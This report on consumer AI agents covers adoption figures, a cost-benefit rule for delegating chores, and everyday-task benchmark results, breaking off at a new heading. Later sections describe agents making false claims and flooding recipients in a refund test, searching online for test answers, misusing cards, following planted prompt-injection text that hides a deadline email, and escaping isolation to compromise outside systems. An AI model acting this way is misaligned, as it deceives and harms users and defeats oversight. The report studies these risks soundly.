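Between 10 and 24 July 2025, 31.1 million people logged in to Ctrip. Of these, 1.9 million, or 6.1%, had ever started a chat with Wendao. Most of those hadn't made a habit of it. Only 188,647 of them, about one in ten, had a chat that appears in the researchers' data from 10 June to 15 August.

The team also grouped each person's visits into "journeys", starting a new one after a gap of 48 hours or more and splitting any that included several orders. Of 253 million journeys, 192,402 included a chat, or about one in 1,300. That figure understates Wendao's popularity among people planning a trip, because the typical journey took 11 minutes in the app and ended without an order. Many of those people may only have wanted to check a train time.

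Wendao's early adopters were unusual. Among users aged 50 and over, 10.7% had tried it, compared with 4.6% of those under 24, and women were slightly more likely than men to have done so. Adopters also spent more than twice as long in the app as other users. Yan and colleagues suggest that conversation helps people who find keyword searches awkward, but they point out that heavy users also see the icon more often. If the first explanation is right, consumer agents could eventually appeal to a different group from the software engineers and marketers who adopted Comet.

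Questions about attractions made up 42% of requests to Wendao, compared with 18% for hotels. When a journey included both chats and hotel searches, people most often went back and forth between the two. They seem to have used the assistant for open questions, such as what to see in a city, and continued to search and choose for themselves.

### Why surveys give much higher numbers

Surveys suggest that many consumers already use AI to shop. In an Adobe survey cited by Yan and colleagues, 38% of American consumers had used generative AI for online shopping. PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments, reports that 48% of online shoppers use AI before buying (*48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying*, 2026) and describes a rapid move to AI for product research (*61 Million Shoppers Now Start Their Search With AI Assistance*, 2026).

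None of these figures measures delegation, because they include people who ask a chatbot for advice and then place the order themselves. PYMNTS adds to the confusion by introducing its 48% figure with the claim that AI agents "have moved from the wish list to the shopping cart", although using AI before a purchase doesn't require an agent. Other PYMNTS headlines from 2026 are more precise, including *Consumers Want AI to Shop With Them, Not for Them* and *AI Takes the First Step in Shopping While Consumers Keep the Buy Button*.

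Survey questions about trust come closer to measuring delegation, but the answers depend heavily on what people think they are being asked to trust. Hale (2026), in *Are we finally starting to trust agents?*, reports on an Accenture survey from June in which 74% of consumers said they trusted a personal AI agent more than their best friend. Only one in ten trusted agents to complete a transaction without their approval. Someone can easily prefer an agent's advice on which phone to buy, since most people's best friends don't know much about phones, and still not want it to spend money unsupervised. The lower figure is the relevant one for full autonomy, though it leaves out people who would happily delegate a purchase if they could approve it at the end.

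Part of the gap also arises because surveys count people, often including anyone who has ever done something, while Uber counted orders in a single week. Suppose the one in ten people who trust agents to buy without approval place Uber orders as often as everyone else, and use an agent for 1% of them. Agents would then place 1,000 of every million orders, which is still more than 600 times the number Uber counted.

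The rest of the gap is probably between what people say they would do and what they do. It is easy to agree in a survey that an agent could do the shopping. Letting it do so means choosing an agent, connecting accounts, sharing a payment card, and remembering to use it the next time they order dinner. In December, Webster (2026), in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, described consumers as giving up control "one key at a time", with people who have more experience of AI, or more pressure in their lives, ready first. That is plausible, but people who are ready to delegate may not have done so yet.

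A survey could get much closer to Uber's measure by asking, "In the past seven days, did an AI tool place an order for you, so that you didn't have to place it yourself?" It would also need to ask which tool they used and what it bought, because some people would otherwise count automatic repeat deliveries.

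## Which everyday tasks are worth handing over?

Agents may have booked only four Uber rides in a week because booking a ride is already so easy. Whether a task is worth delegating depends on how much trouble it is to do, as well as on how good the agent is. As a rough break-even rule, delegation pays when:

*value of time saved > (chance of failure × cost of failure) + price of the run*

The time saved is the time a person would need to do the task, minus the time spent instructing the agent and checking its work. Its value is what the person would pay to save it, which varies with the person and the task. This fits Webster's finding that people under more pressure are more willing to delegate, since a spare hour is worth more to them. A failure is any run that leaves the job undone or done wrongly, and the resulting loss includes the time needed to fix it as well as any money lost. The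 price is what the user pays for the run, which may be nothing if the product is free or their subscription has some allowance left.

### Two cases at $30 an hour

Suppose someone values their time at $30 an hour and takes 50 seconds to book a ride. Telling an agent where to go, then checking the pickup point and the fare, might take 25 seconds, saving about $0.21 worth of time. If there is a 5% chance of a mistake that costs $10, such as a car sent to the wrong terminal, the expected loss is $0.50. Even a free agent wouldn't be worth using until it got fewer than about one ride in 50 wrong.

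Suppose the same person needs two hours to compare home insurance policies, or 15 minutes to instruct an agent and check its choice. The agent saves an hour and three-quarters, worth $52.50. That is far more than the expected cost of $12, which is $2 for the run plus $10 for a 20% chance of a $50 failure. The task is worth handing over even though this agent fails four times as often as the one that booked the ride.

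| Task | Time to do it | Time to instruct and check | Value of time saved | Expected cost of failure | Price of run | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride | 50 sec | 25 sec | $0.21 | $0.50 | $0 | −$0.29 |
| Meal order | 90 sec | 25 sec | $0.54 | $0.50 | $0 | $0.04 |
| Insurance comparison | 2 hours | 15 min | $52.50 | $10.00 | $2.00 | $40.50 |

The $50 cost of a failure is arguably too low. If the agent's comparison is useless and the person has to start again, they lose $60 worth of time. Adding that to the $50 raises the cost of a failure to $110 and cuts the net gain to $28.50. The agent is then worth using only if it fails less than about 46% of the time.

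The price of running an agent matters most for small jobs. *日常生活成AI最大考驗？* (張, 2026) reports on ShellBench, a test of agents on everyday personal tasks. Two OpenAI models did about equally well on it, one at $1.01 a run and the other at $0.17. Even $0.17 would use up most of the saving on a ride, though booking a ride should take less computing than a typical ShellBench task.

People can easily underestimate how long it takes to check an agent's work. They can check a ride's fare and pickup point at a glance, but they would have to repeat much of the comparison to confirm that an agent found the best insurance policy. Invoices also take time to check, because a duplicate looks fine until somebody goes through the earlier payments. In one group of ShellBench tasks, agents recommended a duplicate or wrong payment 40.3% of the time.

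### Tasks that are already quick, or enjoyable

On Uber's November earnings call, its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, made much the same argument about rides. According to Osmonbekov, he said the median customer takes 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order from Uber Eats, and so is unlikely to turn to an agent. Even a perfect, free agent that needed no instructions or checking would save only 50 seconds a ride, worth $0.42. For someone who takes two rides a week, the time saved would be less than an hour and a half a year.

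Meal orders roughly break even in the table, and agents placed far more meal orders than ride bookings in Halloween week. This only weakly supports the rule, because meals and rides differ in other ways. For example, someone planning dinner can wait for an agent to work, but someone standing in the rain wants a car now.

The median Uber Eats order takes 90 seconds, but a complicated one, such as lunch for twelve colleagues with three allergies between them, could take half an hour. Uber has built a tool for one of the slower tasks, grocery shopping, that fills a basket from a photo of a handwritten list or a recipe. Khosrowshahi said these baskets are about twice the average size, though that may be because people with long lists are more likely to use the tool.

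Airbnb's Brian Chesky argued that choosing where to go and where to stay is part of the pleasure of a trip, and said 80% of travellers like researching their trips. For them, the time saved could have zero or even negative value, because even a perfectly reliable agent would take away something they enjoy.

But people who enjoy planning a trip may still dislike parts of it, such as opening forty listings to find out which cottages have a cot and no stairs. Users of Perplexity's Comet browser often asked its agent to search for lodging but seldom to book it, so they were handing over at least some of the research. Airbnb plans to start releasing its own agent early next year, and Chesky wants it to help guests plan a whole trip, so he objects more to general-purpose agents than to AI help.

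Chesky says outside agents are good at "simple routine tasks". Khosrowshahi's figures suggest that many of these are too quick to be worth handing over. If both are right, agents are most useful for long, dull tasks.

### Chores that nobody gets round to

Both executives compare the agent with a customer who would otherwise do the task. Many chores never get done at all, and delegating one of those doesn't save any time. It costs a few minutes of instructing and checking, and the gain is the money or trouble that neglect would have cost. The rule then becomes:

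*chance of success × benefit > value of time spent instructing and checking + (chance of harm × cost of harm) + price of the runs*

An unreliable agent can still be useful for tasks that its user would otherwise never do. If it tries and fails to claim a refund that the user would not have pursued, the user is hardly worse off. An agent that succeeds half the time would be a poor choice for filing a tax return but might be a good one for contesting bank fees.

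TechRadar's *5 clever ways your ChatGPT Dot could save you money* gives two examples for OpenAI's dots: catching price increases and getting money back on past purchases. Suppose a phone company adds $10 a month to a bill and cancels the increase for half of the customers who complain. An agent that reads each bill and drafts the complaint is worth an average of $60 a year to a customer who would never have noticed the increase. Setting up the agent and approving the complaint takes five minutes, which costs $2.50 if the customer's time is worth $30 an hour. If the agent also raises a false alarm in each of the other eleven months, and each takes two minutes to dismiss, that costs another $11. Twelve checks at $0.17 each cost about $2. The false alarms cost more than everything else combined, but the customer still gains about $44.

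Price-drop refunds are harder to profit from, because the agent has to check more often. If a shop refunds the difference for 30 days after a purchase, a daily check at $0.17 costs about $5 per purchase. That is worth it for a television but probably not for a kettle. But a simple price tracker could do the daily check for almost nothing and start the agent only when there was a refund to claim.

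The harm can also exceed the amount at stake. In Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day claim window had closed. Simulated recipients answered all their messages. One assistant, Grok 4.7, sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of a member of parliament. Another, Fable 5.1, told five organisations about the user's mother's illness and falsely blamed it for the late claim. Vals AI chose a refund that nobody could get, which probably made the assistants behave worse. But a person who has neglected a claim often doesn't know whether it is still valid, and may not be watching what the agent sends. Limiting the number of messages, or requiring approval before each one, would remove much of the risk but take some of the user's time.

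Monitoring also requires an agent to work reliably for months, and so far agents are inconsistent on long tasks. All seven models in *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a test of long-running life tasks, scored low, and each model's results varied noticeably between runs.

### What people say they want help with

OpenAI's *LifeVal* tests how well AI completes everyday tasks, such as finding childcare and dealing with government paperwork. To choose the tasks, OpenAI started with two time-use datasets, which record how people spend their days. It then asked a representative sample of 3,995 people several questions about how much they would want a personal assistant's help with each task. The selected tasks cover caregiving, health, education, household administration, personal finance, shopping and government services (박, 2026, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*).

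OpenAI's announcement doesn't break the answers down by task, as 박 points out, so it doesn't show whether people want help with childcare more than with taxes. In the published examples, one user wants to fill in a Texas application for food assistance. Another is looking for a full-time nanny who knows first aid, doesn't smoke and charges $25 to $30 an hour. A third has a new doctor and needs a summary of medical records going back to a brain cancer diagnosis 26 years ago.

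These jobs are much more like the insurance comparison than the ride. They take hours, and several could do serious damage if they went wrong. The nanny request limits that damage because the agent only has to find three candidates, and the parents interview them and choose. An agent that produces a shortlist can save most of the work without making the decision, although it might still reject the best applicant without anyone noticing.

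They also depend on having a lot of information about the user. 新智元's *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026) reports that the models did far worse when the researchers removed the extra background for each task. Users therefore have to spend time explaining their circumstances, give the agent access to records that already contain them, or accept more failures.

OpenAI's accompanying paper estimates that American consumers would pay $1.7 trillion a year for a perfect assistant that did all the selected tasks, according to 新智元. That is about $525 a month for each of roughly 270 million American adults. 新智元 gives slightly different totals from OpenAI's announcement, with just over 3,800 respondents and 148 tasks rather than 3,995 and 169.

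That is far more than people pay for AI today. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, used card records covering 174 million consumers and found that 2.9% of Americans paid for a major AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them on plans costing $30 a month or less. People value chatbots at more than they pay for them. The Stanford working paper *What is Generative AI Worth?* used choice experiments to estimate how much money users would accept to give up chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the median was $11.40 and the mean $124.50, so a minority value them very highly.

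These figures don't refute OpenAI's, because a perfect assistant would be worth more than a chatbot. The survey is better evidence of the kinds of help people want than of what they would pay for it, since it asked about an imaginary perfect product. If the researchers added up separate answers for each task, the total could also exceed what any household would pay for all of them together.

The people who would gain the most from delegating tasks to an agent may be the least likely to pay for one. According to 新智元, the LifeVal paper notes that many low-income households miss out on benefits because they can't get through the paperwork. An agent that completed a food assistance claim could be worth hundreds of dollars a month to such a family, yet Egan and colleagues found that paying for AI is most common among younger and higher-income people.

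### How often do such chores come up?

No one seems to have published a count of how often a household faces chores like these. Time-use diaries are a poor substitute, because a job that comes up once in five years barely registers in them and a neglected one takes up no time at all. The Rutgers University conversations suggest a rough lower bound of two a year, counting only those about a person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation.

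If people typically have only two such chores a year, it is hard to sell them a subscription for those chores alone. A user on a $20-a-month plan with no charge per run gains about $30 to $43 from each insurance comparison, depending on whether a failure means starting again, and would need six to eight such chores a year to cover the $240 annual fee. A user with fewer would do better to subscribe for a month and cancel. Egan and colleagues found that the major AI providers keep only 20% to 45% of their paying customers from one year to the next, though their data don't show whether rare use is the reason.

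When a task is rare, it is also hard to learn whether an agent does it well. Someone who delegates one comparison a year to an agent that fails 20% of the time has a 41% chance of seeing no failures in four years. An agent that monitors something for the user partly solves the problem of remembering to use it, since it can contact the user first. In late October, OpenAI began letting dots text some American subscribers with updates that might be relevant (OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026)). But users will soon mute an agent that sends too many irrelevant texts.

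Delegating a moderately tedious weekly chore could be worth more than delegating a rare, painful one. Suppose a weekly grocery order takes half an hour, instructing and checking the agent take eight minutes, failures cost an average of $2 a week, and each run costs $1. The user gains $8 a week, or $416 a year, about ten times the gain from one insurance comparison. Saved lists and repeat orders already shorten many people's weekly shop, which would reduce that gain.

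An agent tends to save the least time on tasks that come up often enough to build a habit, because companies have good reason to speed up anything their customers do often. That is presumably why booking an Uber takes 50 seconds. Companies have much less reason to speed up refunds and cancellations.

The best exceptions may be recurring chores that involve many companies, because no single company can streamline them. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) lists reconciling expenses, replying to long email threads and sorting files among the tasks in ShellBench, which its designers based on more than 10 million records of people using agents. A typical task comes with 188 files of emails, receipts, calendars and chats. Few people would enjoy reading them, and some of this work comes back every month.

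## How reliably do agents finish everyday tasks?

In the strictest tests from late 2026, the best agents fully completed between half and two-thirds of everyday tasks. That is close to the break-even rate for some of the jobs that seem most worth delegating. The two-hour insurance comparison, for example, is worth handing over only if the agent succeeds more than about 54% of the time, assuming the person has to start again after a failure.

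### Strict tests of single tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test, with 84,600 attempts at 100 tasks. It tested 19 models in five harnesses, the programs that let a model read files and take actions.

In one task, the agent has to pick a restaurant for Zainab and her friends that evening. A saved web page lists Marlowe Bistro as open, but an email confirms that it is closed for a private event. A Thai restaurant has a table, but at a more distant branch. The agent must find a place that everyone can reach, afford and eat at, then write a short note naming the files it used to decide on budget and timing.

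A typical task has seven or eight yes-or-no criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. Another AI model judges 90 of the tasks, and code checks the other ten. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, 62.5%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The average across all models and harnesses was 42.9%. These figures combine three settings for how much reasoning a model does. At the highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra had the best pass rate, 66.4%.

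On the dinner task, agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed only 220 times. In 518 attempts, the only fault was that the note didn't name the right files. The request asked for those names, which would help Zainab check the choice quickly, but she would still have got a good dinner without them. Criteria about naming sources appear in 77 of the 100 tasks, so the pass rates probably understate how often agents produce something usable.

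The judge also makes mistakes. People graded 278 of the same decisions and disagreed with 12 of the judge's 198 passes and 16 of its 80 fails. A single wrong fail makes a good attempt count as a failure, and a wrong pass can make a bad attempt count as a success. Koc and colleagues didn't check the judge's verdicts on whole tasks, so the true pass rate could be higher or lower.

ShellBench agents work with saved files and simulated apps. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests agents on the live web, with 77 tasks such as finding a bag under $75 for a full day's backpacking or recommending studio flats within a budget. Because many answers can be right, the team set the grading criteria in advance instead of a single correct answer. Software checks things like arithmetic, and a model compares the agent's claims with the web pages the agent cites. The model then scores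 each part of the work from 1 to 5. The work passes if it scores at least 85% overall and at least 3 on every part.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks (54.5%). Across all 23 combinations of model, harness and reasoning setting, agents passed 32.3% of the time. The best result was 8 out of 12 on planning tasks and 12 out of 25 on comparisons.

If that 52% failure rate applied to the insurance comparison and each failure cost $110, the user would lose about $7 on average by delegating it. But many of the failures in EverydayBench were near misses. Across four of the best configurations, 57% of the parts fell short of full marks, but nearly three-quarters of those scored 4 out of 5. A user could often fix such a fault in a few minutes instead of starting again, which would make the job worth delegating.

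However, one of the test's rules makes the agents look more reliable than they are. When a crash or timeout interrupted an attempt, the team repeated it until it ran without interruption. A customer would probably count a crash halfway through a task as a failure.

These results also don't directly measure how well consumer products perform. Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first on EverydayBench but came ninth on ShellBench. Running the same model in a different harness typically changed its ShellBench pass rate by several points. Neither team tested the harness of Meta's agent, Muse, which more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up in its first six weeks, according to Meta figures cited by Koc and colleagues. A Meta model, Muse Wonder Full, passed 47.4% of attempts in the other harnesses.

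### Why the same model can score 77% and 22%

OpenAI's LifeVal makes agents look much more reliable than EverydayBench does, even for the same models. VibeLifeBench, which tests tasks that last for weeks, makes them look less reliable.

| | LifeVal | ShellBench | EverydayBench | VibeLifeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Setting* | Browser and chat histories | Files and simulated apps | Live web | Simulated services |
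| *Scoring* | Average reward | Strict pass | Strict pass | Partial credit |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.4% | not tested | 22.1% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 80.0% | not tested | 42.9% | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.6% | 62.5% | 49.4% | not tested |

GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6% on LifeVal's 169 tasks, while the older GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 49.3%. GPT-6 Astra's score is an average "reward" over several tries at each task, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't define the reward. *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* points out that it may include partial credit, so the score doesn't mean that the model completed four in five tasks.

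An agent's score can depend heavily on whether partial credit counts. Suppose a task has eight requirements and an agent meets each one 94% of the time, independently of the others. Its average partial credit is 94%, but it meets all eight only 61% of the time (0.94⁸). If it improves to 98% on each requirement, its average partial credit rises by four points, while the share of attempts that meet all eight rises by 24 points, to 85%.

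In the table, the LifeVal score rose by only three points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, while the number of EverydayBench passes rose from 17 to 38 out of 77. This could be because the newer model mostly completed tasks that the older one had nearly finished, which would raise the score a lot on a strict test like EverydayBench but only a little on LifeVal, which gives partial credit. The recent flattening of LifeVal scores therefore isn't good evidence that progress on everyday tasks has slowed.

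OpenAI built LifeVal and has used it for the past year to track its models and decide what to improve, so its models may do better on LifeVal than on tasks that OpenAI hasn't studied. According to 新智元, the graders run on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Nobody outside the company can rerun the test or try a rival's model on it, because OpenAI hasn't released the full set of tasks or the grading code. *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* (DoNews, 2026) lists scores for three of the published examples: 93.1% for finding a kindergarten, 98.0% for organising flood volunteers and 90.4% for planning a diabetic parent's meals. All three are well above the average, so these examples make the models look better than the full results do.

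One big advantage of LifeVal is that it uses people's real ChatGPT histories. An agent planning a dinner may have to find an allergy the user mentioned months earlier. 新智元 also reports that one grader checks whether the agent did what it reported, such as buying a ticket, while another gives a zero to any attempt that takes a technical shortcut. The most common remaining problem for GPT-6 Astra was wrong information or advice.

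Live and simulated tests have different weaknesses. On the live web, a correct answer can become wrong. When Huang and colleagues rejudged the same finished work 30 days later, its average score fell from 69.0% to 61.4% because prices and other details on the cited pages had changed. A simulation avoids this problem and lets an agent spend pretend money, but it can leave out the logins, CAPTCHAs and badly designed forms that stop agents on real sites.

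ShellBench and VibeLifeBench also connect agents directly to apps, so they don't test how well an agent operates a screen. The best evidence here on that skill comes from OpenAI's own reported results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Forty minutes is fine when an agent works overnight, but far too long when someone is waiting to approve a dinner order.

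### Tasks that last for weeks

Agents do much worse when they have to manage a task over time. The 200 tasks in *VibeLifeBench*, built by the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and Evolvent AI, run for a median of 29 simulated days. In one, the agent plans a 20-day trip to Japan for a user and their parents. The mother's passport expires too soon for her to enter the country, and the diabetic father needs a doctor's letter to carry insulin on the plane. The agent also receives a phishing email disguised as a demand for a visa fee. The user mentions none of this, so the agent has to spot each problem in the background material and deal with it.

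About a fifth of the events in these tasks are silent, meaning the agent gets no message about them. For example, a flight's status might change to "delayed" in the airline's system, and the agent would find out only if it checked the booking again.

The score is the share of weighted checks that an agent passes, so it gives partial credit. Even so, the best of the seven models, Claude Opus 5, averaged only 32.5 out of 100. It did best on shopping (51.1) and worst on organising team events (21.8). The seven models passed between 18.5% and 32.0% of the checks that depended on noticing a change and updating the plan.

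Two things besides poor agents probably contribute to these low scores. Some checks require the agent to keep specific, linked records of its work, and the models almost never passed those. A traveller might not care about missing records as long as the trip went well. The models tested are also older than GPT-6 Astra. Newer models do much better on EverydayBench, so they would probably do better on VibeLifeBench too, though perhaps by a smaller margin.

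The missed changes are more worrying for consumers, because catching price rises and chasing refunds are among the most promising uses for agents. A company could reduce the problem with ordinary software that makes the agent check every booking each morning, instead of relying on the model to do so without being prompted. But the agent would still have to work out how a delayed flight affects the hotel, rail and dinner bookings.

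### How small errors add up

An agent can be very good at each step and still often fail at the whole errand. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any error ruins the result, its chance of success is:

- 20 steps: 0.99²⁰ = 82%
- 50 steps: 0.99⁵⁰ = 61%

An agent would need to get about 99.9% of steps right to finish a 50-step task 95% of the time. By the same arithmetic, cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% would reduce failures from two tasks in five to one in 20.

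Unlike the agents in this model, real agents can notice and fix mistakes, for example by seeing that the basket contains two kilos of rice and removing one. If an agent fixes 80% of its errors before they do any damage, its rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and its success rate over 50 steps rises from 61% to 90%.

Errors also tend to come in groups. An agent that misreads the budget at the start may choose the wrong hotel, flight and restaurant. Suppose an agent does 100 errands of 50 steps each and makes 50 errors. If the errors are spread at random, they spoil about 40 errands. If they come in groups of five, each within a single errand, they spoil ten at most. So of two agents with the same error rate per step, the one whose errors are grouped can complete many more errands.

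*VibeLifeBench* offers some evidence that errors build up during a task. Claude Opus 5 passed 52.0% of the checks in the first third of a task but only 37.7% in the last third, and every other model declined too. Early mistakes may have carried forward, or the later checks may have been harder. However, overall scores had almost no correlation with the number of simulated days in a task and only a weak negative correlation with the number of stages, so the number of steps in an errand is a poor guide to whether an agent will finish it.

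### Success on average and success every time

Someone who delegates a weekly grocery order needs it to work every week. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has only a 33% chance of getting five independent orders right in a row (0.8⁵).

But repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent either. Koc and colleagues ran every task three times with the same model, harness and reasoning setting. With GPT-6 Astra's average pass rate of 62.5%, the results would look like this if every task were equally hard and each attempt were independent:

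| GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench | Expected if independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all three attempts | 24% | 48.8% |
| Passed at least one | 95% | 75.1% |

GPT-6 Astra passed all three attempts in about half of these sets, none in a quarter, and one or two in the other quarter. After a failure, the agent usually fails again, so retrying helps much less than the average suggests. One success is a fairly good sign, since these figures imply that after passing once, GPT-6 Astra passed the other two attempts about 78% of the time.

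This pattern is better for frequent tasks than for rare ones. A person who orders groceries every week can find out within a month whether the agent does it well, and stop delegating if it doesn't. For a yearly insurance comparison, they would have to rely on other people's experience or on tests like these.

Real errands also vary more than repeated test attempts. The shop may redesign its website, or the user may want a birthday cake along with the usual order. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Answering a question is much simpler than running an errand, so agents probably lose at least as much consistency when the details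 of a task change.

### Failures that a pass rate hides

Koc and colleagues graded safety separately from correctness because an agent can produce the right result in an unacceptable way. Overall, 17.1% of attempts failed at least one safety criterion, as did 11.2% of the attempts that met every correctness criterion. The figure was lower for the best models, at 6.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 4.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

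"Safety" is defined broadly here. In a task about the profits from a market booth, the agent must not use draft figures for the settlement or publicly show identifiers from card and bank transactions, and about a quarter of attempts broke that rule. The most common safety failure among the public tasks was proposing a plan that didn't properly cover a child's school pickup, which happened in 646 of 846 attempts. No real child was involved, and just failing to mention the pickup could count as a failure.

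The 17.1% may also be too high, because human graders agreed with only 10 of the 17 safety fails they reviewed, compared with 81 of the 84 safety passes. Still, a test that graded only correctness would have counted thousands of these attempts as successes.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, shows why it helps to check what agents do as well as how they score. The team ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine tests, covering coding, web use, science and customer service, then used a language model to help inspect the logs. Some agents had searched online for the test itself instead of solving the task. An agent that finds the answers this way can score well without being able to do the job for a customer. The logs also showed some agents misusing credit cards while booking flights.

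That paper also found that more reasoning made agents less accurate in most of its comparisons, but this finding now looks outdated. In ShellBench, 18 of the 19 models did better at their highest reasoning setting than at their lowest. Consumers may not get that benefit, though, if companies use lower settings to save money.

### Will the gains in software carry over?

Agents have improved quickly at programming. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's mostly software tasks, the figure was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours, and METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*,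 2026).

Few household errands take a person 27 hours, so length doesn't explain why even the best agents fail at them as often as they do. Agents probably do better at software largely because it is easier to check. A coding agent can run its program, see the error and try again until the program works. There is no equivalent test for whether a family will like a nanny. Companies can also train models on huge numbers of programming tasks with automatic grading, which is harder to do for tasks that depend on a person's tastes and circumstances.

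Huang and colleagues provide some evidence for this by comparing the faults of four high-scoring configurations with those of six low-cost ones. The figures below are the percentages of graded parts that lost marks for each reason.

| Fault | High-scoring | Low-cost |
|---|---|---|
| Output missing or in the wrong format | 1.1 | 8.2 |
| Required items not all found | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| User's unstated need not looked into | 7.5 | 12.6 |
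| Need looked into but not reported | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| Fact not found on the cited page | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Claim goes further than the cited page | 9.1 | 5.4 |

The better agents made almost no format errors, which software can detect automatically. They were hardly any better at telling users about a problem they had found, and they more often exaggerated what a source supported, although this usually lost them only one mark. This compares stronger and weaker agents rather than older and newer ones, so it doesn't prove that these faults will persist, but it suggests that a generally stronger model won't automatically fix all of them.

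Agents have still improved a lot at everyday tasks. The pass rate on EverydayBench more than doubled between OpenAI's releases of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. METR also reports that models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score. The gains in software therefore seem to carry over at least partly to everyday tasks, and a failure rate measured in late 2026 could be well out of date by mid-2027.

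The faults that remain may be hard for users to notice. In one EverydayBench task, a user planning to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it out for short stays wants a quick check of the market. GPT-6 Sol, at its maximum reasoning setting, wrote that the property would have to be legally eligible but didn't check the local rules. A buyer relying on an accurate, well-organised market report could still end up with a cabin they weren't allowed to rent out.

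## What can go wrong when an agent holds a person's accounts and money?

An agent that passes every test of everyday tasks could still cost its user money. A stranger could trick it with planted text, a seller could steer it towards a worse product, or it could do something the user never wanted. Pass rates are a poor measure of these risks, because in most of the tests nobody tries to interfere with the agent.

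These risks put off some people who would otherwise like the help. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert interviewed for CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, said he finds personal agents tempting but doesn't trust Muse or dots with his email, bank details or health records. He worries that somebody could take advantage of the agents, and that the agents could go beyond their instructions.

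### Planted instructions

Ordinary software keeps commands apart from data. If someone types "delete all orders" into the address field of a well-built shopping site, the site stores those words as an address. A language model receives everything as one stream of text, including the company's rules, the user's request, and any web pages and emails the agent has opened. Developers can label the parts that come from the user, and OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. But the model only learns a tendency to do this, so it may still follow an instruction it reads on a web page.

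Prompt injection exploits that weakness. OpenAI says planted text could appear in emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums or any web page. A successful attack could, in theory, make an agent forward a private email, delete files or send money, according to the company.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition where 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to trick 13 models in simulated tasks. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and didn't reveal it in its final message. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. Text in a marketing email gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

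All 13 models were vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker can keep trying, and finding a text that works takes about 200 attempts on average at 0.5% and about 12 at 8.5%. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so the participants weren't running out of attacks. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all, which is a reason not to expect general progress to solve the problem.

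Real attackers have a harder job than the contestants, who could read the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for this kind of attack, rather than an estimate of how often it happens. The models they tested also date from late 2025. Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, has since repeated it several times, most recently in August 2026, with scenarios that include unintended payments, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

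Products on sale have been vulnerable too. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and another corrupted an agent's memory. These were demonstrations, and there seems to be no public count of customers who have lost money this way.

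### Going further than the user wanted

People rarely list everything an agent shouldn't do. An agent told to "get my monthly spending down" could suggest a cheaper phone plan, or it could cancel the gym membership that the user's partner relies on. A human assistant would probably ask before cancelling. An agent may treat the goal as permission for any step that helps reach it, as one did in Vals AI's refund test when it sent 187 messages about a £350 train ticket.

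OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that, during tests of hacking ability, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for these tests, so the incident is a poor guide to how often a shopping agent would overstep.

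It does illustrate why greater ability might not help. If a payment fails, a weak agent may stop, while a stronger one may find and use another saved card. An agent can also finish the job properly and still break a rule. This happened in about one in nine of the otherwise correct attempts on ShellBench.

### Steering the agent's choice

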